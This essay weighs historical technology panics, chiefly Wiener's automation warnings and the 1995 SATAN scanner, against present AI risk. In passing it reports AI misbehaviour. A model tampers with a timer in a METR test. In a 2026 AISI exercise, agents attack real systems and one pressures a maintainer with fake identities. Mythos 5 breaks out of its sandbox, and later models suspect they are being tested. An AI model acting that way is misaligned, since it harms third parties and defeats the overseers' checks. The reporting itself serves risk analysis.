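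Samuel was not impressed. He told Burck that the program used only knowledge a person could have. He said it won because its memory and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That may be a good reason to deny that the program was wiser than Samuel, but it also supports Wiener's point about speed, because if Samuel needed years to check an analysis, he could not have stopped a bad one within seconds.

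The phrase "put in" can mean that a machine's design and what people have fed into it cause everything it does. In this sense Samuel was right about his checkers program, and he would be right about a modern chatbot. The phrase can also mean that people intended or foresaw what the machine would do, and in that sense he was wrong about his program and would be wrong about a chatbot. The engineers who build a chatbot choose its training data and a method for scoring its answers, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that no one sets by hand. No one at METR told the model to tamper with the timer, and its developers presumably did not want it to.

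Samuel's argument is strongest against the idea that a machine will suddenly want things for itself. Wiener invited that reply when he compared machines to clever slaves who came to dominate their masters, and when he warned that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle. But the argument does not address the case of the bottle factory owner, whose own instruction to the machine ruined him. An essay in The American Scholar defends a view like Samuel's and dismisses fears of robots taking over, but its author concedes that robots will do what people have told them to do, "not necessarily what we want them to do", and that a robot may do something disastrous if its designer has overlooked a critical factor.

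Samuel did make an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which people might one day build and which might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody understood the brain's connections well enough to copy them. He believed that people would become better able to control such a machine as they came to understand thought.

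Engineers have since built AI without meeting that requirement. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, distant relatives of the Perceptron, a simple learning device that Burck described in the same article. Their makers trained them without first copying the brain's wiring or working out how thinking happens. Samuel's reassurance depended on that understanding coming first, so it does not apply to these systems, though this does not mean they will turn against anyone.

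He remained unconvinced by Wiener, and in 1981 wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears "largely unjustified". He added that Wiener would have worried much more if he had foreseen how far computers would come.

### Repeated failure or early foresight

People have used such warnings to support opposite conclusions. Anslow argues that in each generation an expert says the machines are about to take over, and each time they don't. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, takes the other side. Its author was struck by how much of the 1960 paper matches current concerns about AI. One of Anslow's readers argued that so many early warnings, if anything, suggest "that such concerns are grounded". The archive doesn't cover all of them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin,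 2018) reviews English-language writing since the 1860s on machines that reproduce and evolve.

The argument that predictions about technology repeatedly fail is strong on timing. In 1949 Wiener thought machines that could run whole factories were "on the verge of being built". Optimists were no better at this. In 1957 the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Wiener was more careful about chess, reporting that some of his friends expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years but declining to make a forecast of his own. According to an annotated copy of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, it took roughly 23 years. This poor record is a reason for caution about claims today that dangerous machines are five years away, although forecasts can also underestimate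 the pace of progress, as Wiener did when he doubted machine translation.

But a warning can come early and still be right about what a machine would do once it existed. Inventors failed to fly for centuries before the Wright brothers, and their crashes showed only that nobody had built the right machine yet. Likewise, the absence of a machine takeover in 1863 or 1960 is almost no evidence of what more capable machines will do, because no machine of those years could have attempted one.

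The foresight reading also has a weakness, because many people can share an idea for a long time without its being true, and later writers may have got it from earlier ones. Wiener cited Butler, and Anslow thinks Wiener has influenced the people giving warnings today. If so, their agreement is partly inherited and should count for less than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

It makes more sense to judge Wiener's claims separately. His forecast of mass unemployment was wrong. His account of machines that follow instructions too literally showed foresight, because he described the problem decades before engineers ran into it in learning systems. His warning that intelligent machines might come to dominate people has not yet been proved right or wrong. He made it conditional on the machines becoming "more and more efficient", and machines have become more efficient since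 he wrote.

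## The SATAN network scanner and Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Anslow wrote about Claude Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had announced it in April and let only selected organisations use it. Pessimists Archive compared the worry about Mythos to the outcry in 1995 over SATAN, a free program that searched computer networks for security holes. People had also predicted disaster from SATAN, but the internet survived.

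This is one of the archive's closer comparisons. Both programs find weaknesses that a defender can repair and an intruder can exploit, so both raise the question of who should have them. But the comparison is reassuring only if the reasons SATAN did not bring down the internet also apply to Mythos.

### What SATAN did

SATAN stands for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Its authors were Dan Farmer, who ran network security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Wietse Venema, a programmer at Eindhoven University of Technology. They had already warned in a 1993 paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, that people were breaking into computers all over the world every day.

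An administrator gave SATAN the address of a computer or a network. The program checked which services each machine offered, such as email or file sharing, and in its most thorough mode also tested for eleven weaknesses. It then listed its findings, with instructions for fixing each problem. An Australian security team said that all eleven weaknesses were already known and had a fix or a workaround, and Stikvoort (1995) passed its advice on to Dutch users in *SATAN / SANTA*.

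SATAN reported problems "without actually exploiting them", as *What SATAN Is* (1995) puts it. Anyone who wanted to attack a machine on its list had to do so themselves, with other tools. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, credited SATAN with "a primitive form of artificial intelligence". CERT (1995), an American centre that dealt with internet security incidents, called the same feature a "simple rule-based system".

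### What people predicted

Mike Higgins, head of the US Defense Department's computer security team, said that releasing SATAN was "like handing a gun to a 12-year-old". The Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995) reported that he and others had asked Farmer to give it only to a few people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused. Silicon Graphics, under pressure to discipline him, fired him that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*.

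Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, went further than Higgins. He compared the release to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools, and expected the internet to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". The program's name and devil logo encouraged such language, although Farmer also supplied a small program called Repent that changed every "Satan" to "Santa".

Farmer also predicted damage, saying that "a great number of systems will get hammered by this thing". He said he and Venema were writing it for that reason, because administrators would then race to repair their systems. CERT was more measured, saying that the weaknesses were old but that an easy tool for finding them would increase the threat to sites that hadn't dealt with them.

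Some people weren't worried. Joshua Quittner of *Time* expected SATAN to be another Michelangelo, a computer virus that had caused an unfounded scare a few years earlier. Internet users joked about signs that SATAN had invaded your network, such as every key except the 6 going dead (Los Angeles Times' *SATAN Should Deliver a Helluva Birthday* (1995)). Erickson (1995) was ambivalent in *Call Me Irresponsible*, an editorial in a programmers' magazine. He said he would be pretty mad if someone used SATAN to wreck a system he had built, but would call SATAN a success if it encouraged people to keep their networks secure.

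### What happened

Farmer and Venema released SATAN on 5 April 1995, and people downloaded more than 10,000 copies within a few weeks. Christopher Klaus, who ran a security company, wrote to the Bugtraq mailing list, "Hey, are we still here??" and joked that the internet had survived hordes of hackers. A reply in the list's archive is dated 7 April, so he wrote this no more than about two days after the release.

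Klaus thought SATAN needed too much memory and too much extra software to appeal to most intruders. Ley (1995), writing from a German computer emergency team, disputed his technical points and noted that Klaus was promoting a scanner of his own. Klaus had also asked the right question, whether CERT had seen a sharp rise in break-ins since SATAN's release, but neither man had an answer.

A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, but suggested it was only a matter of time. The internet was never wrecked. Computer emergency teams had published fixes for the holes beforehand, so their preparations may have prevented the disaster.

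Farmer's later work makes that unlikely. Farmer (1996), in *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, surveyed about 2,200 computers, most of which hosted the websites of banks, newspapers, federal agencies and other prominent organisations. Nearly two-thirds of the computers hosting these prominent sites had serious potential weaknesses, about twice the rate among machines he had picked at random. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that Farmer rated 31 per cent of the sites highly vulnerable and another 34 per cent somewhat vulnerable. Intruders had defaced the Justice Department and CIA websites that year, though Garfinkel doesn't connect SATAN to either attack.

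The internet had therefore kept working for twenty months while many sites were insecure and a free tool for finding their weaknesses was in wide circulation. Parker's prediction was a false alarm. But the survey is also evidence against Farmer's promise that administrators would rush to fix their systems. Many clearly had not, although a single survey cannot show whether sites had been even less secure before SATAN. CERT's milder warning remains unresolved, since some careless sites may well have been harmed without anyone tracing the damage to SATAN.

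### The argument for wide release

Farmer argued that "the holes are there whether or not my program exists" and that intruders would get such programs anyway. The hacker Kevin Mitnick had stolen an early copy of SATAN from Farmer's computer before the release. If only a chosen few defenders had the program, everyone else would know less about their own networks than the intruders did. Farmer concluded that the safest course was to give it to everyone and let the danger force administrators to act.

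Pessimists Archive extends this argument to Mythos and wishes every network administrator had the model. Anslow borrows Farmer's complaint that his critics wanted to keep powerful tools "like magic swords" in the hands of "the computer gods". He ends by asking whether the story holds a lesson or this time is different. He leaves the question open, which is more cautious than the strong form of the curated-history argument.

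The article doesn't mention that SATAN's developers released the program that reported holes but kept back their tools for breaking in. *What SATAN Is* says that intruders had much more capable tools than SATAN, and that the developers had such tools themselves, but that "giving them away to the world at large is not the goal". Mythos can both find holes and break in, so the developers' example supports the free release of a scanner more than the free release of Mythos.

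Klaus thought the panic over SATAN was silly and recommended that everyone use it, but he also thought its release should have been more controlled. The article doesn't account for this combination of views. In *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) explained that he restricted his commercial scanner to particular networks and had not heard of a single intruder using it. He made money from that policy, but he was right that someone can expect no disaster and still think a tool should be restricted.

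### How capable Mythos is

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making Mythos sound powerful, so tests by outsiders are more useful than its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the first results in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

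The second test resembled a real attack more closely. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

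A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos's April result.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

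Newer models have since passed a harder test. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

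The Zero Energy result also calls for some caution, because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and no people were watching the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026)).

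### Comparing them property by property

To learn from an old technology, it helps to ask why it turned out as it did and whether each reason still applies. This table lists properties that could have affected how SATAN turned out, and leaves out details that had no effect, such as Farmer's waist-length hair, which reporters loved.

| Property | SATAN | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it finds | Eleven known ones, all with a fix or workaround | Known and new ones |
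| What it does with them | Reports them | Can report, exploit or help repair them |
| Skill the user needs | Enough to install it on a Unix computer, and more to attack anything | In AISI's tests, little beyond giving it a goal and network access |
| Speed | Scans quickly, but a person has to carry out any attack | Sometimes completes a simulated attack that would take a person 20 hours |
| Who has access | Anyone, free, from the first day | About 50 partners at first, later vetted organisations and some business customers |

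The first property probably matters most. A careful administrator in 1995 could close every hole on SATAN's list before the release, but nobody can install a fix for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that, according to Anthropic, one of its internal models found flaws in Google's Chrome browser, which Google catalogued under 62 identifiers and then patched. An intruder with the same model could have found them first.

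SATAN also added little to what serious intruders already had, as its developers said. That was not true of Mythos in April 2026, when no other model AISI had tested could match it. A would-be intruder who lacked the skill to break in using SATAN's list of weaknesses might still be able to instruct Mythos to do it.

SATAN was a mild tool that anyone could get, while Mythos is powerful but Anthropic has restricted access to it. So it is too early to count the worry about Mythos as another false alarm. If 2026 ends without a catastrophe, the restriction may be part of the reason, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

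SATAN's history is weak evidence about whether releasing Mythos to everyone would have been safe, because Mythos lacks the properties that made SATAN fairly harmless. These differences don't show that such a release would have been a disaster.

### Agents that entered real systems

Several incidents that became known after Anslow's article raise a problem that hardly came up in 1995. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

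The agents were supposed to solve a security exercise. AISI ran it 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a later version of the model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it.

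*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) also describes similar incidents at AI companies. In tests, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta's Muse Spark altered a real website's database. In another test, Mythos 5 reached a real security company's database.

The agents might have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in simulated copies of the AISI exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

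SATAN had a milder version of this problem. Its exploratory mode could stray into scanning other people's computers, and CERT told administrators to set firm limits before running it. But a stray scan only collected information, and SATAN could not deceive anyone to get further.

Farmer and Higgins disagreed about who should have the tool. In 2026, AI companies and a government institute had the agents. They were roughly the responsible users Higgins wanted, but the agents still got into real systems or tried to. This makes SATAN a less useful comparison for Mythos, but it also means that restricting access is not enough to make such a system safe.

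The harm was limited, and Anthropic reports progress since. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, and the models could solve most of them only by escaping from it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic admits this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

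### What defenders gain and lose

Some evidence from 2026 supports Farmer's case for openness. The first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos, had found more than 10,000 flaws by June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work on the Firefox browser with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Farmer hoped the same would happen across the whole internet. Older code benefits too. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a conflict between two security settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

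Restrictions keep those gains from other defenders. In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including companies defending their own networks, until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Fable, the version Anthropic sells to the general public, blocks penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Honest testers without Anthropic's approval get an answer from a weaker model.

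An open model may have helped in at least one emergency. A headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* credits GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Hugging Face's defence against the July intrusion. Restricting a model also gains only limited time if a competitor can match it within weeks, as GPT-5.5 nearly did.

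But finding more flaws does not mean that anyone will fix them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims with its public record of flaws. By November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and the record listed 217 of them as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the record showed 202 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Even so, most of the findings were still waiting for a person to check them.

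Incorrect reports add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

Farmer's survey had found the same bottleneck in 1996, when many administrators had not installed available fixes. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April 2026, volunteers like Stenberg would probably have received far more reports, while an intruder would have needed only one exploitable flaw. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source maintainers free scans of their code on request. Like SATAN, the service gives them a list of security holes, but it does not give everyone else the model that found them.

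## The archive in the AI debate, from Andreessen's essay to the coffee thread

Anslow left his question about Mythos open, but in 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, had used the archive to support a definite answer about AI in general. His essay, published on 6 June that year, was nearly 7,000 words long. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He was therefore writing at least partly for lawmakers.

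### Andreessen's essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He credited the archive with making the pattern "vividly clear". He added that this was not even the first panic about AI, and linked to Anslow's article on Norbert Wiener, published at most a few days earlier.

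He then conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a moral panic does not mean that "there is nothing to be concerned about". This concession rules out the strong form of the curated-history argument.

But Andreessen then said that a moral panic is irrational "by its very nature", because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria, and that the public was in the middle of one about AI. A fear is inflated only if it exceeds what the danger warrants. Nobody can learn how dangerous AI is from the history of electric lighting, so he needed facts about AI to support his claim.

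Andreessen first discussed who benefits from alarm. Economists sometimes explain reforms by an alliance of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", named after the believers who wanted America to ban alcohol and the smugglers who got rich from the ban. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the Bootleggers are executives who want regulation to shield them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He admitted that attacking people's motives is not enough. A self-interested warning can be true, and his own firm stands to gain if lawmakers leave AI alone.

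He then answered five fears in turn. On extinction, he argued that AI is "math – code – computers" and not a living thing that evolution has shaped to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a computer will start hating people, but it doesn't address Wiener's worry about a machine that carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. When an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project during AISI's security exercise in 2026, the threat to the maintainer didn't depend on whether the agent was alive.

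Andreessen also called the fear of extinction from AI unscientific, because the people who hold it don't say what would prove them wrong. He was right to ask for that, but he then compared them to an apocalypse cult. Being in a cult might explain why people believe something false, but someone has to show that it is false first.

Andreessen answered the second fear, that AI will flood society with hate speech and misinformation, mostly by warning about censorship. He thinks any system for restricting the worst content will grow to restrict much more. Even if he is right, the misinformation could still do harm. On inequality, he argued that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone, as Tesla planned to do by starting with an expensive sports car and moving on to cheaper models.

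Andreessen relied heavily on history only when discussing jobs. Machines make goods cheaper, he argued, which leaves people with money for other things, and making those things creates new jobs. By late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats job fears as the best example of exaggerated fear leading to bad policy.

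The record is good, as the failure of Wiener's forecast showed. But Andreessen went further and claimed that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", even if AI could do all the work people do now. In that case, he wrote, demand would explode and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and AIs as they could. He didn't explain why they would hire people for the new jobs if machines could also do those more cheaply.

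He agreed with the fifth fear, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He concluded that companies should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win.

The archive does very little to support this conclusion. Andreessen's five answers would be no stronger or weaker without the paragraph that cites it. The citation mainly makes readers less inclined to take the fears seriously before they reach the arguments. It seems to have had that effect on a Daily Maverick columnist who had recently been persuaded by gloomy accounts of AI. In *We're not all going to die*, the columnist called Andreessen's essay "refreshing and convincing" and recommended the archive, describing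 its clippings as "amusing in hindsight". The columnist's examples included warnings about cars and air travel, both of which have killed many people.

The critic Alan Jacobs annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay with objections. He asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, "Where are those people in the Pessimists Archive?" Jacobs is not a doomer, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. The archive does include a few such people, such as the health officers of 1918 and the headline writer who warned that the Walkman could cause deafness, but a reader has to do some research to learn that they were right.

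Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls an AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" when listing benefits, but says AI is only code and wants nothing when answering fears. Andreessen could reply that a tutor can behave kindly without feeling anything. That is a good reply, but by the same reasoning a program could also behave dangerously without wanting to.

### Waiting for the panic to pass

Five weeks before Andreessen's essay, the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had made a similar case in more detail. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle". In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know about a new tool. In "Rising Panic", alarm spreads through activists, threatened industries, journalists and politicians. In "Deflating Fears", the public gets used to the tool. In "Moving On", people laugh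 at the old warnings while the alarmists find something else to worry about.

Castro and Grady apply the cycle to printed books, recorded sound and film, and place generative AI near the top of the "Rising Panic" stage. In ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), a press release for the report, Castro says exaggerated concerns have "crowded out reasonable discussion". He and Grady advise lawmakers to pass no new laws aimed at generative AI until the technology reaches the last stage of the cycle.

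Grady and Castro use old clippings effectively in one place. Tristan Harris, a former technologist who campaigns against social media companies, had said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, and they point out that people did. Because Harris's claim was about the past, a few newspaper articles from the 1890s are enough to refute it, however small the alarm over bicycles was.

Their advice to wait has less support in their own examples. They write that when past fears didn't come true, this "does not mean there were no risks in the first place", because society and markets often adapted. Some of that adaptation took place while people were still worried. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, and a poll found that 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against it. The union later ended the ban in exchange for royalties. They also accept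 that Sousa had a legitimate complaint about copyright, and that age ratings for films have merit. If lawmakers and unions had waited until the worry had passed, musicians might have had a much weaker case for payment.

They also treat the fear for musicians' jobs as unfounded, because recordings did not replace live shows. But live shows can thrive while many musicians are out of work.

It is also hard to know when the last stage has begun, because people can stop worrying about something that is still harmful. In 1924 workers died at an American plant that made the lead additive for petrol, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The alarm died down, and drivers went on burning leaded petrol for half a century. A lawmaker in 1930 would have correctly concluded that the public had moved on, even though the lead was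 still poisoning children.

Grady and Castro are more convincing when they test what a critic says about AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky had claimed that chatbots would misunderstand the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", and they used an answer from ChatGPT to argue that he was wrong. But when they mention a newspaper report about a man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, they mostly compare it to the old stories about novels and suicide. They are right that one death does not prove the chatbot caused it, just as a copy of *Werther* in a dead person's pocket did not prove that the novel was to blame. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to a person who is thinking about suicide, so someone would have to read the conversations to find out whether it made things worse.

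### Ng's question

Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a great many people online, recommended the archive on Twitter on 4 November 2023. He praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations" such as electricity, bicycles and elevators, and wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would appear there too once the current alarm "dies down". Pessimists Archive displays his post.

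Ng described the collection accurately. If its subject is alarm over innovations that turned out to be beneficial, AI belongs in it only if AI also turns out to be beneficial, which is what the two sides disagree about. He also put the point as a question, so it would be unfair to read it as a proof. In a 2019 endorsement on the same page, Pinker says only that the archive puts "today's tech moral panics in historical perspective".

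In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng later explained why he thinks knowledgeable people hold extreme fears. He writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly, and that some entrepreneurs have talked up the dangers of their technology to attract investors. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, seems to hold a similar view. Belshaw (2026) reports in *On the importance of Open Source AI* that LeCun, speaking at a United Nations event, drew an analogy with the printing press and used the phrase "medieval obscurantism". Both men could be right about what companies want, and governments should be wary of rules that a large company helped to write, but a danger that a firm exaggerates to win customers may still be real.

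### The overpopulation comparison

Hardly anyone expected bicycles or elevators to kill millions of people, so they are an odd match for a fear of extinction. The archive's newsletter tried a closer comparison on 31 March 2023. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, Archie McKenzie (2023) likened Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. Anslow published the article but didn't write it, so it is only indirect evidence of his own opinion.

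In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He also predicted that the end would come within 15 years. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, but the famines he expected did not happen. McKenzie credits farming, which became three times as efficient while the population doubled.

Plant breeders had begun developing more productive wheat decades before Ehrlich wrote, partly because they worried about food supplies. Their success proved his forecast wrong, since he had said it was too late for anything to work. A milder warning, that the world needed much more food to avoid famine, would have been correct.

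McKenzie's comparison with the fear of overpopulation shows, as the bicycle example can't, that acting on a warning isn't always the safe choice. In response to that fear, India sterilised people by force and China introduced its one-child policy. McKenzie thinks a pause in AI research would also do harm, by delaying drugs that could save lives. This is a good reason to examine a warning carefully before acting on it, but it is not evidence that the warning is false.

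He also quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe should answer that question. McKenzie says Yudkowsky never will, and points to a remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten in about 2027 or 2028, but their survival would not refute a claim that they had a fair chance of surviving.

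Grady and Castro found a clearer failure in Yudkowsky's old prediction that the "Singularity" would arrive by 2021. They define the Singularity as the end of humanity, but the word usually means a point at which machines smarter than people change the world beyond recognition, for better or worse. Yudkowsky got the date wrong, as Wiener and Simon did in their predictions.

McKenzie does discuss AI itself. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing a strong chess program. McKenzie replied that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules and lets a program improve by playing millions of games against itself. A reader commented under the Pessimists Archive article that this explains why engineers mastered chess first but doesn't show that they will fail at harder things.

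The reader also responded to McKenzie's point that extra intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. The reader agreed that there are probably limits, but said nobody has shown that they lie just above the cleverest human. Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and computers have neither constraint. Researchers can investigate this disagreement, but Ehrlich's record doesn't help settle it.

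Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a longer list of predicted disasters, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Nuclear war hasn't happened yet, but it is a strange thing to include among failed predictions. The weapons work, thousands still exist, and governments have spent decades trying to avoid using them.

### What Anslow says about AI

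Anslow is clearly on the side of the optimists. McBride's *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech* advertises an interview in which Anslow names seven groups that he says hold back every new technology and threaten the future of AI. He also discusses why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong".

He has a point about incentives. A columnist who predicts disaster gets attention at once, and few readers will remember the prediction ten years later. But people who wrongly promise that a product is safe often escape blame too, and the companies selling it may have made their money by the time the mistake is clear.

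*The only AI fear to take seriously*, by McBride, announces an interview in which Anslow says he takes one fear about AI seriously, but it doesn't name the fear. The interview also covers how to predict real technological risks more accurately. The announcement promises a "Three P's" framework that predicts every technology panic in history. Predicting panics isn't enough to identify the real risk among them, so Anslow evidently thinks something besides the history of panics is needed. He is more careful here than readers who know him only through the clippings might expect.

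### When everything gets the same complaint

The archive's most persuasive argument starts from how alike the complaints are. In 1889 the academic John Meiklejohn said the disease of the age was "distraction, hurry" and interest in too many things, and blamed books. The Montreal *Gazette* blamed films and radio for the same thing in 1926. Newspapers accused cheap novels of driving the young to suicide and crime, and later ran headlines such as "Jazz Blamed For Murder". In 1916 Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, blamed the cinema for much of the rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he said the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

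Harmful products attracted such complaints too. Around 1900, American campaigners said cigarettes made boys insane and criminal, and others said much the same of cheap novels. Cigarettes turned out to be deadly, but mainly because of diseases such as lung cancer, which those campaigners did not have in mind. If people say new things will ruin the young whether or not those things are harmful, the same complaint about AI is very little evidence of whether AI is harmful.

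A history of mistaken fears about technology may be a reason to give less weight to alarm about AI, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever anyone makes toast, people in the house are right not to take the noise as a sign of fire, but they still have to check the kitchen to know whether it is burning.

The argument also works only for complaints that people make about nearly everything, such as "it will ruin the young". It doesn't apply to a specific complaint like "this model altered the program that was timing it". Who is complaining matters too. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that took up the subject in 2024, thought the comparison with old panics fitted worries from high-status people who knew little about AI, but didn't account for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are among the field's leading researchers. The Manhattan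 Project physicists who warned about nuclear weapons would be a closer match for them.

Experts can still be wrong about their own inventions. Farmer wrongly expected SATAN to do a lot of damage, and Wiener was wrong about jobs. But an expert's warning usually comes with reasons that other people can check, and its resemblance to an old headline doesn't show that those reasons are wrong.

### The coffee thread

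In spring 2024, a Twitter thread compared the fear of AI to old fears of coffee. Its author was probably Daniel Jeffries, who writes about AI. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 says that Jeffries argued for the comparison and that LeCun made it too. LeCun may also have shared the thread, but that is less certain.

The thread was about how people in power had once feared coffee, which nearly everyone now considers safe. According to the thread, kings and queens saw coffee houses as "breeding grounds for revolution". Alcohol sellers, who were losing customers, also objected.

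Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post that also has an audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He summarized the thread as saying that people once worried about coffee, coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe. Jeffries might well have put it differently, since this is an opponent's summary. Alexander compared this reasoning to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

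He first looked for a general principle behind the thread and considered two. One was that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The other was that the world never ends, but nobody thought coffee would end the world, and some disasters do kill millions.

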